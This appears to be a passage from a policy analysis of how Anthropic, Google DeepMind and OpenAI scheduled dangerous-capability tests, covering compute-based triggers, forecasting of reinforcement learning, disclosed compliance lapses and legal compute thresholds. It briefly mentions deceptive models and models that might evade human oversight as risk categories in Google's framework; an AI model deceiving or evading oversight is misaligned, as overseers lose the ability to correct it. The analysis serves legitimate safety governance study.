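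OpenAI may still have been disappointed with GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes the company considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI has not published the figures, so the compute comparison and the reasons for choosing a smaller model are outsiders' estimates.

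A rule based on pretraining would have wrongly ranked GPT-5, OpenAI's new flagship, below GPT-4.5. On physical compute alone, a tenfold increase over GPT-4 would have required one round of tests for GPT-4.5 under Anthropic's 4x interval and three under OpenAI's 2x interval. If OpenAI used the same pretraining recipe for GPT-5 with a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, the refitted Chinchilla formula implies that GPT-5's reducible loss would be about 50% higher than GPT-4.5's, and its effective compute would be a tenth of GPT-4.5's.

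Better pretraining methods would have made up some of the difference, but probably not enough. Even with GPT-4.5's pretraining compute and a full year of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7x, GPT-5 would have stayed below both the 4x and 6x intervals. OpenAI's promise to test after a "major algorithmic breakthrough" fits the case better, if someone at the company decided that reasoning training counted as one.

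GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A rule that required a test after each 4x increase in physical operations since GPT-4 would never have required one for those models. If the rule also counted better pretraining methods, at 2.7x a year, the total growth would be at most 36x, enough for two rounds of tests in a period when reasoning models first appeared.

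Post-training has since come to use too much compute to leave out of the total. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months, but expected the growth to slow within about a year, once post-training made up a large share of the total. At that point, a rule that counted all training compute would begin to reflect post-training. It would still leave out longer thinking and new tools, and it's unclear whether it should include the compute of a larger model that wrote some of the training data.

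### Forecasting reinforcement learning

If developers could forecast the results of reinforcement learning as well as they forecast loss, they could extend the old rules to cover it. Khatri and colleagues made the first large attempt, with more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R is the pass rate, the share of attempts that give the right answer. The pass rate starts at R₀ and levels off at A. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With made-up values of R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 2 and C_mid = 5,000 hours, the pass rate is 0.40 after 5,000 hours, 0.52 after 10,000 and 0.58 after 20,000.

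The vertical axis of their charts shows the average pass rate over 16 attempts at each of 1,000 maths problems. These come from the same collection as the training problems, but the model did not train on them. The curve therefore forecasts how well a model will do on new problems of the same kind, which is the closest equivalent of held-out loss.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run for a model with 8 billion parameters and predicted the rest, up to 100,000 hours. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, they fitted up to 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000. Both runs followed the curve closely, but the extrapolations cover factors of 2 and 2.8, compared with 10,000 for OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. They also continue runs already under way. Each curve is fitted to one model and one set of training data, so a developer can't use it to predict how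 a larger model would respond.

The ceiling also depends on details of the method. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Some methods that looked better early in training ended up worse. Runs with small batches kept improving on the held-out problems after they had stopped improving on other benchmarks, so relying on the held-out problems alone can mislead.

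In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such forecasts carry over to other subjects. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on maths problems and another on maths and programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Forecasts for maths and for the average over all tests held up well. Those for programming and planning were much less reliable, although the curves had matched the early results closely.

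Unlike the S-shaped curve, a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute has no ceiling, but the two often looked almost the same over the first 200 steps. Afterwards the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming followed the S-shaped curve and levelled off. A developer partway through a run may therefore be unable to tell whether most of the gain is over or still to come.

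Longer forecasts have worked for programs that play games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average game scores were too irregular to extrapolate, but that a rating similar to the one used for chess players rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, which allowed forecasts for up to a hundred times more compute. A company would need a comparable measure for dangerous tasks, and nobody has published one.

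### New abilities or rare ones made common

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it use its best existing methods more often. The answer matters for early warning because, if a skill is already present but rare, testers can find it before reinforcement learning by sampling the model many times, as Hu and colleagues did.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence for the second view, with some complications. After maths training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different approaches per question, down from 3.24. Its single-attempt scores rose on many maths tests, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts fell. On BoxNet, a task at which the original model rarely succeeded, the single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. About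 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in 16 samples from the original model, though 16 samples are too few to show that the original model never uses those approaches.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in chess. Reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move. A safety team can therefore learn very little about what a model will do after reinforcement learning from a few failed attempts before it.

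### What pretraining loss still predicts

Shen and colleagues also provide the best evidence that pretraining loss remains useful. They pretrained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Their results fit the formula

score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

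where L is pretraining loss, C is the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. At any given C, models with lower pretraining loss nearly always scored higher (the rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99). Each tenfold increase in C added a constant amount, g, which was larger for models that had seen more pretraining data. A language model with a billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

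So loss can help forecast the result of a known amount of reinforcement learning, at least in small models with a fixed method, but it can't replace a record of that amount. Two models with equal loss will differ if one received ten times as much reinforcement learning, as o3 did compared with o1. A company could write a rule that uses both loss and the amount of reinforcement learning, although it would first have to show that it can estimate g for dangerous tasks.

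In some conditions, lower pretraining loss goes with a worse final model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that pretraining for too long can make models of several sizes and designs perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect it calls catastrophic overtraining. Its theoretical analysis suggests that the damage is worst when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from the pretraining text, and that it may then be unavoidable. Shen and colleagues saw no such reversal, perhaps because they did not pretrain for long enough relative to model size. Overtraining would cause a rule based on loss to require tests too early, which seems the safer error, but testers who fine-tune an overtrained model may also get less out of it than someone with a better method would.

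Another approach is to forecast a range. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the score a developer can expect to reach, with high probability, after post-training a model with a given pretraining budget. A range suits a safety team better than an average because models with similar pretraining compute differ widely. However, the range is based on post-training methods people have already used, so a new method could take a model beyond it.

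### The calendar clause

Anthropic and Google had added their three-month clauses because they knew that effective compute would miss some of these gains. By version 2.2 of its policy, in 2025, Anthropic had lengthened the period to six months. It had to begin a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, and ideally finish within about a month.

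Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for these improvements. A footnote links to Davidson and colleagues' survey as a guide to the techniques, so the company knew about compute-equivalent gains. The published estimates were rough, so it was reasonable not to build a rule on them.

A fixed period limits the gain only if progress is steady. The table compares Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year with faster possibilities. The last row assumes that extra post-training compute is worth as much as extra pretraining compute, as Epoch AI initially judged it to be.

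| Assumed progress | Gain in three months | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 3x a year | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| One new technique worth 5x | 5x | 5x |
| The arrival of reasoning training, worth about 10x | 10x | 10x |
| Post-training compute growing 10x every four months | 5.6x | 32x |

The longer period matters even at the steady rate. A company could let effective compute grow by almost 4x and let almost the full period pass before either clause required a test. With a three-month period, the combined gain is at most about 5.3x, just inside the original 6x buffer. With a six-month period, it is at most about 6.9x, so a model that had narrowly missed the alarm could pass the threshold before the company had to test it again.

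A shorter interval would reveal a sudden advance sooner but would not make it smaller. At 3x a year, a gain of 10x should take about two years, but reasoning training delivered it in one step. The test in Version 2.2 partly reflects this limit, because it covers only whether a model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic said it left some headroom for later improvements but found their size very difficult to estimate.

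The clause was still worth having. In a case like GPT-5's, it might have been the only fixed trigger in Anthropic's policy to require a test. It also applied to models already in use, which can improve as people find better prompts and tools. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order an assessment at any time, which is probably the best protection against a sudden advance by the company itself.

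A developer could also measure more of these gains than outsiders can. It has its own models, trained in the same way at different sizes, and could run each with and without a new technique. That would avoid most of the weaknesses in Davidson and colleagues' estimates and show whether the gain increases with scale. The developer could then run the next test sooner whenever the measured gain used up too much of the buffer. For long autonomous tasks, it would have to compare one agent with another, because the models without tools would all score zero.

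## How companies applied and rewrote the rules

Anthropic rewrote its first policy in October 2024, after just over a year. Google and OpenAI replaced their compute-based intervals in early 2025. Testing rules of this kind can fail if a company forecasts a model's abilities wrongly, uses a measure that misses a real gain, or doesn't do what it promised. Better science may fix a poor measure, but outside checks are needed to deal with broken promises. Anthropic has admitted to small breaches of its rules, and at least one of its models improved at programming by more than one might expect from the company's compute trigger. The companies' forecasts are the hardest to judge, because few of the public ones are precise enough to score.

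### Testing under Anthropic's first policy

According to *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company tested a model for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy before release if it had reached four times the compute of the last model tested. Anthropic also tested unfinished models that reached this threshold, and retested its most capable model every three months.

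The best-documented round of tests was on Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the model significantly outperformed Claude 2 on most text tasks. The testers did not believe it had crossed any of their warning levels, but they had little confidence in their methods. Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) quotes their report, in which they expected to have "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". Their way of removing the model's refusals was worse than training a version without refusals from the start, and might have damaged its abilities. They also thought their prompts and tools were far from the best possible, especially in the weapons tests.

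Three months later, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an internal test of fixing bugs and adding features to open-source software, it solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Yet the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the model did not reach the 4x increase in effective compute that would have required a full round of tests. Outsiders learned only that the model was below this threshold, so they can't tell whether it was close.

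The coding score's rise from 38% to 64% was a gain in a relevant skill, since Anthropic's autonomy tests consisted largely of technical computer work. Effective compute could still have grown by less than 4x, even if it was measured correctly. If the negative logarithm of the coding score fell as fast with compute as GPT-3's did on addition, the rise would take only about 2.3 times the compute. The problem would then be the interval between tests, which was too long for a skill that improves this quickly, rather than the measure. Anthropic did assess Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it lists an overview of those capability assessments alongside the one for Claude 3 Opus.

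### The lapses disclosed in October 2024

When Anthropic revised its policy, it also reviewed how well it had followed the old one. It disclosed four shortcomings and judged that all posed minimal risk.

Anthropic finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline and used the extra time to improve its elicitation. The delay was very likely harmless. If post-training yields a 3x gain each year, as the company informally assumed, three days add about 1%.

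Anthropic had also replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy. It considered the new tasks a better test and blamed an ambiguity in the old wording. Stein-Perlman at first made the more serious charge that the 2023 policy defined ASL-3 partly by a 50% success rate on the autonomy tasks, but that Anthropic, in its report on Claude 3 Opus, treated the same score as a warning level below the real threshold. He withdrew the charge after another commenter pointed out that the policy had listed the five tasks only as placeholders. The threshold itself referred to a whole class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

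On the commenter's reading, if the five tasks were typical of that class, a model would set off the alarm only at the threshold, leaving no buffer. A sample of five could also easily miss a capable model. One that could do 60% of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of a random five about 32% of the time, and so not set off the alarm. Counting a task as passed after one success in ten tries may have offset some of this risk.

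Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best). Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) suggests that these techniques might have made the models perform "slightly better". In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded "significant under-elicitation", but thought the models were so far from the thresholds that it didn't matter.

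That conclusion may well have been right, but Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning at more than 9x on many tests, though much less with another set of models. Omitting a gain that large could use up the whole 6x buffer. Anthropic would then have been relying on a larger distance that it had not measured.

The last lapse was that Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain, which it did not name, to establish the 6x buffer. It said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had used observation and rough predictions. It thought this was acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

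This breach matters more than the missed deadline, because a 4x interval only works with a buffer larger than 4x. Better compliance could not have fixed it, since Anthropic had promised a buffer that it did not know how to measure. The company deserves credit for disclosing the problem, which outsiders would have struggled to discover.

### What version 2.0 changed

Anthropic kept the 4x interval and removed most of the other numbers. In the changelog, Anthropic gave a reason for each of the main changes:

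| | 2023 policy | Version 2.0 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety buffer | 6x | No fixed size, informal forecasts instead | Evaluation science is too immature to predict the right buffer |
| Calendar interval | Three months | Six months | Teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones |
| Elicitation | 1% of training compute | Match the effort of a realistic attacker | Specific methods go out of date |
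| Choice of tests | Specified in advance | A fresh argument for each model | The most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one |
| Autonomous replication | Triggers ASL-3 | Triggers further tests and preparation | At the level first considered, it would not require ASL-3 |

Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer, writing that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions". Because the buffer had only been a design goal, dropping it weakened public accountability more than actual protection. While the buffer was in place, an outsider could at least ask Anthropic how it knew that a model was 6x away from danger.

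Informal forecasts had to partly replace the buffer. In each full round of tests, staff would estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would score on the same tasks when the next round began. Anthropic called both open research questions and hoped to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them for judgments about risk, which implies that it could not yet rely on them. The company promised to publish summaries of its capability reports but did not specifically promise to publish the forecasts, and outsiders cannot check how often the forecasts are wrong if it keeps them private.

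One footnote kept a little of the old margin. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than a 4x increase until the ASL-3 measures were ready. This limit is sensible, but it is discretionary and depends on someone recognising that the model is close to the threshold.

The wording of the longer calendar interval also left room for more than six months between tests. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a full round of tests was due. Stein-Perlman pointed out that if this meant every two months, the company could check after five and a half months, find that no test was required, and not check again until seven and a half. Anthropic staff thought the meaning was clear enough, and he accepted that they intended no more than six months, but he objected that he couldn't tell other people the company had firmly committed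 to it. He thought six months was acceptable for the time being, but would want tests of the final model before release once models came closer to being dangerous.

### From raising an alarm to making a case for safety

Version 2.0 also changed what Anthropic had to do when the evidence was unclear. Under the 2023 policy, the company continued unless a model passed a warning test. The new version required it to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, barring surprising advances in post-training. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having reached the threshold.

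To make this case, staff must identify the most likely routes to harm and explain why no important one is missing. They also need strong test evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. The tests must use versions of the model without safety training, which would hide those skills, and staff must consider what a realistic attacker could add with tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting. If a model did badly on a weapons test but the testers suspected their prompts were at fault, the old rule would have let training continue, while the new one counts that doubt against the model.

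This is a better rule for a company that can't measure its safety margin, because ignorance leads to more protection instead of less. It also gives a lot of power to the people who judge the argument. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body consulted on policy changes. Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both had helped lead the 2020 scaling-law study, so they knew the limits of loss forecasts unusually well.

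SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, criticised the new policy for replacing precise definitions with vague ones. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a SaferAI staff member who described Anthropic's approach as "trust us to handle it appropriately". He noted that the old autonomy threshold was a 50% success rate, while the new threshold for automated research had no fixed test. Stein-Perlman agreed that the policy had become vaguer, but thought the old one had never been as precise as SaferAI implied, because its tasks were only illustrations.

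Both criticisms are compatible with Anthropic's reason for the change. A test chosen for a particular model can be more accurate than one written into a policy a year earlier, but a company under pressure can also more easily choose a bad one. Independent auditors could reduce that risk. An Anthropic employee doubted that anyone could yet perform such an audit. Someone from METR replied that METR's capacity was limited, but that companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. Version 2.0 provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

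In another footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

### A threshold defined by effective compute

Version 2.0 also introduced the threshold that ties automated AI research to effective compute. The threshold is growth of about 1,000x in a year, which is twice the usual rate on a logarithmic scale.

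Stein-Perlman noticed that this demands much more than a doubling of the progress that AI systems could plausibly cause. In Anthropic's estimate, 4.2x of the usual 35x a year comes from physical compute and the remaining 8.4x from better algorithms and post-training. If physical compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the other improvements have to supply

35² / 4.2 ≈ 290x a year

in place of 8.4x. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 2.7 times their normal rate, not twice. A company could therefore see AI systems double the pace of algorithmic research and still be well short of the threshold.

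He also objected that a company has to infer effective compute from noisy benchmarks because nobody observes it directly. By the time the company has seen 1,000x growth over the past year, the current pace is probably even higher. Anthropic partly addressed this delay by including projected growth as well as observed growth. But projecting growth again requires a forecast, this time of a whole field's progress.

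### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covers a model that can fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The higher level, AI R&D-5, covers a dramatic acceleration of progress. Anthropic also added a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The existing threshold for helping people with basic technical training became CBRN-3.

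In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the next safety level's tests before developing a model at the current level. It explains in the policy's changelog that the promise added unnecessary complexity because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Its shorter web notice mentioned the new commitment but not the one it replaced. The news site Obsolete covered the change in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

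The reason is fair but incomplete. CBRN-4 did give the company a higher weapons threshold to test against, and Anthropic expected that it would require ASL-4 safeguards. But Anthropic left the details to a future update, which made any warning less useful for preparing.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3. It narrowed the security standard the company would have to meet by excluding all sophisticated insiders, whereas earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the feared weapons scenario requires many people to have unguarded access, which is more likely to come from a widely shared way around the safeguards than from a stolen copy. The argument is reasonable for that threat, but loosening a requirement days before it first applies reflects poorly on rules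 meant to bind a company in advance.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released two reasoning models, Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic (2025) described their safety tests in a joint system card. The company had not established that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 capability threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action".

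Anthropic had foreseen this situation in a footnote to version 2.0, which described a possibly long period when the company could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. The new burden of proof made a practical difference in its first major case, because under the 2023 rules a model in that position could have stayed at ASL-2 as long as it remained below the warning score.

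Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under ASL-2 because it judged the model sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold. But the company had also seen improvement in the relevant areas, and it warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. This forecast was informal and gave no numerical probability, so it is weak evidence of forecasting skill, but it was public and was borne out.

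The two releases were only about three months apart, half the time allowed between full rounds of tests. Part of the change may reflect the move from a mid-sized model to a larger one. Even so, the company went from a model comfortably below the threshold to one it could not confirm was below it, before its calendar rule would have required new tests. This did no harm, because by then Anthropic was assessing its models before each release, so releases effectively set the testing schedule.

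In October 2024, when all of its models were still at ASL-2, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3. They included programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers in real time, slower monitoring for patterns of misuse, and a procedure for closing newly discovered ways around the safeguards. Anthropic also planned to require more than one person to approve access to model weights, and to set out fake weights as traps for intruders. The company had at least seven months to build these protections before Opus 4. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes one purpose of the original policy as "an internal forcing function", and the case of Opus 4 suggests that it served that purpose.

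The early warning worked, but loss forecasts contributed little to it. Anthropic prepared because its staff expected, based on test results and their own judgment, that one of its next models would be dangerous. A rule based on effective compute may have helped determine when they ran some of the tests. Nothing in the public account suggests that they used an extrapolated curve to predict when a model would reach the threshold.

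The precaution also left the old 6x buffer untested. To find out whether it would have been large enough, Anthropic would need to compare the effective compute at which its tests first gave warning with the effective compute at which a model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold. Activating the safeguards without determining whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold was the right decision for safety, but it left the second figure unknown.

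Another weakness is that the ban on training comparable models without ASL-3 security comes too late for the first model to reach a threshold. For that model, Anthropic promises only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Interim measures could include storing the weights on an isolated network, and if no adequate measure was possible, Anthropic would delete them. The 2023 buffer was supposed to give warning before anyone trained such a model. Without it, the only advance warning can come from the previous round's informal forecasts.

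### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In February 2025, around the time it had planned to put its 2024 framework into practice, Google published version 2, which dropped the 6x and three-month testing intervals. Google now intended to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. Version 3, published in September 2025, kept this general approach.

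Google kept the idea of a buffer but didn't give its size. Its tests still had an alert level, meant to show that a model might reach a threshold before the next round of testing. If progress became too fast, the company could test more often or move the alert level. This fixes one defect of the 6x rule, which left no time for testing. But a commitment to test "regularly" sets no maximum gap between tests, and the second trigger applies only if someone suspects an exceptional jump. A jump that appears only under good elicitation could go unnoticed until the next regular test.

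When it announced version 2, Google emphasised stronger security, a clearer procedure for deployment safeguards and the risk of deceptive models. It did not explain why it had removed the two intervals. Given the timing, the 6x rule was in force only briefly, if at all, so there is no record showing whether Google could have measured effective compute well enough to follow it.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its 2x rule with version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which tied testing mainly to deployment. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what its systems can do. OpenAI planned to run automated tests often, saying they would help it keep up with more frequent model improvements, and to use more thorough expert assessments where needed.

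That reason fits the arrival of reasoning models, whose gains a trigger based on pretraining compute can miss. A rule tied to releases applies whenever a model is released, but the tests may come later. Under the 2x rule, OpenAI would have had to test during a long training run. With a release as the main trigger, it could finish training a dangerous model, and expose its weights to theft, before the most thorough tests begin.

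OpenAI also reduced its four risk levels to two, "high" and "critical". A model that reaches "high" must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" must also have them during development. The old "low" and "medium" ratings had required few safeguards, but when a model moved from "low" to "medium", outsiders could tell that it was getting closer to danger. To give the same early notice under the new scheme, a developer has to publish the underlying test results or a forecast.

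## What the rules are tied to in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were testing mainly when they released a model, when a fixed number of months had passed, or when staff judged that a model had become much more capable. All three had stopped scheduling tests by growth in effective compute. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York use raw training compute to decide which models their rules cover. Anthropic also tracks the pace of AI progress, because a sudden acceleration would make every other danger arrive sooner. Using any of these triggers still requires forecasts, but not forecasts of loss.

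### Calendars, releases and judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic promised every three to six months. In each one, the company sets out what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it has, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* tie their rules mainly to releases.

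| Policy | What starts an assessment | What staff must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The three-to-six-month schedule, the release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | How large a difference is significant |
| Google, version 3.1 | The first external release of a new frontier model, or a later version with important new abilities | Whether the new abilities undermine the earlier case for safety |
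| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | The planned release of a covered model | Whether the results, taken together, put the model in a higher risk tier |

An alarm also has weaker consequences than it did in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3 separates what the company will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any other situation.

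Like the earlier calendar clauses, this schedule limits the gain between assessments only if progress stays reasonably steady. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows 3x in six months, less than the 4x that once required a test. At 81x a year, it grows 9x in six months, more than both the old 4x interval and the old 6x buffer. Risk Reports may also describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, so the dates covered by two consecutive reports can be as much as seven months apart.

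Anthropic's extra analyses are meant to catch fast changes in between. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish one within 30 days of determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those the company has already analysed. A slow or mistaken judgement therefore delays the analysis, even if staff are already using the model. Neither rule requires anything during a training run, whereas the 2023 policy required tests partway through.

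Google checks for important new abilities when it finishes a round of post-training. Staff look at a model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may run quick versions of the danger tests. The check covers gains that pretraining loss does not measure. But Google uses it to decide whether a new version needs a full assessment before external release, and may skip that assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

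Version 3.1 keeps the alert thresholds and the safety buffer, whose size is unstated, from Google's earlier versions, so the company still has to forecast how much its models will improve before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but staff conclude that it is still far from the capability threshold and its risks are acceptable, they may adjust the alert threshold. Version 3.1 also adds a lower set of levels for significant but not severe harm, covering weapons and models that might evade human oversight. These levels give the company an earlier point to act.

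OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties and keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own standards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI runs automated tests before a release and adds expert testing where needed. It treats any one elicitation result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It also promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size. Staff must record the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their case for accepting a model's risks. A condition such as "someone doubles the model's success rate with better tools" could work as a precise trigger, but only if staff write it that precisely and someone checks it.

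Rules tied to release don't cover a model while it is in training or used only by the developer's staff, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed ways to narrow this gap. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Amodei has called for laws under which companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training begins, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company made the decision by its own judgement, as none of its written triggers required it.

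An argument made before training is about a model that does not exist yet, so it depends on forecasts more than any test of a finished model does. A developer could forecast the model's loss, but would need to show what the model will be able to do. Scaling laws therefore help much less with such an argument than with planning the training run.

### Training compute in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Act's recitals, this total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

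California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

A developer can usually forecast its own compute well because it chooses the number of parameters and training tokens before the run. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. This predictability lets the EU ask for notice before training ends. Compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data is harder to plan, but the developer can count the operations as it goes.

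Outsiders can also check a claim about compute against physical evidence. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size leaves purchase records and cloud bills, and uses a lot of electricity. Outsiders can't check loss this way, because only the company can measure it, on text that it chooses. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the tenfold increase in compute from the European threshold to the Californian one lowers the loss by only about 0.03 nats. A regulator would struggle to verify a difference that small, but could easily tell a cluster of 10,000 chips from one of 100,000.

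Crossing the threshold implies little change in ability. By the same formula, two models trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would differ in loss by about 0.003 nats, yet the law presumes systemic risk only for the second. The ability that corresponds to the threshold also rises as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, a developer in 2026 could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2023 with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold. Distillation can reduce the compute further. A fixed threshold therefore covers the largest developers reliably, but over time it misses more of the developers who can build a model of a given ability.

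A model also crosses a legal threshold only once. Anthropic's old rule required another test after each further 4x increase, but a model's training compute can grow a hundredfold past 10²⁵ FLOP without crossing a second European threshold. Other rules therefore have to set when developers test, since the thresholds only determine which developers have duties.

In Europe, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets much of the timing for risk assessments and reports. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. During development, they run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. A signatory could still choose a 4x increase in effective compute as a trigger point. Signatories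 generally update their reports to the EU's AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months.

The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties. This is closer to what a safety team needs than a forecast of loss, because it concerns the dangerous ability itself. However, the Code doesn't ensure that the estimate is accurate, and a developer with little evidence may be able to give only a very wide range.

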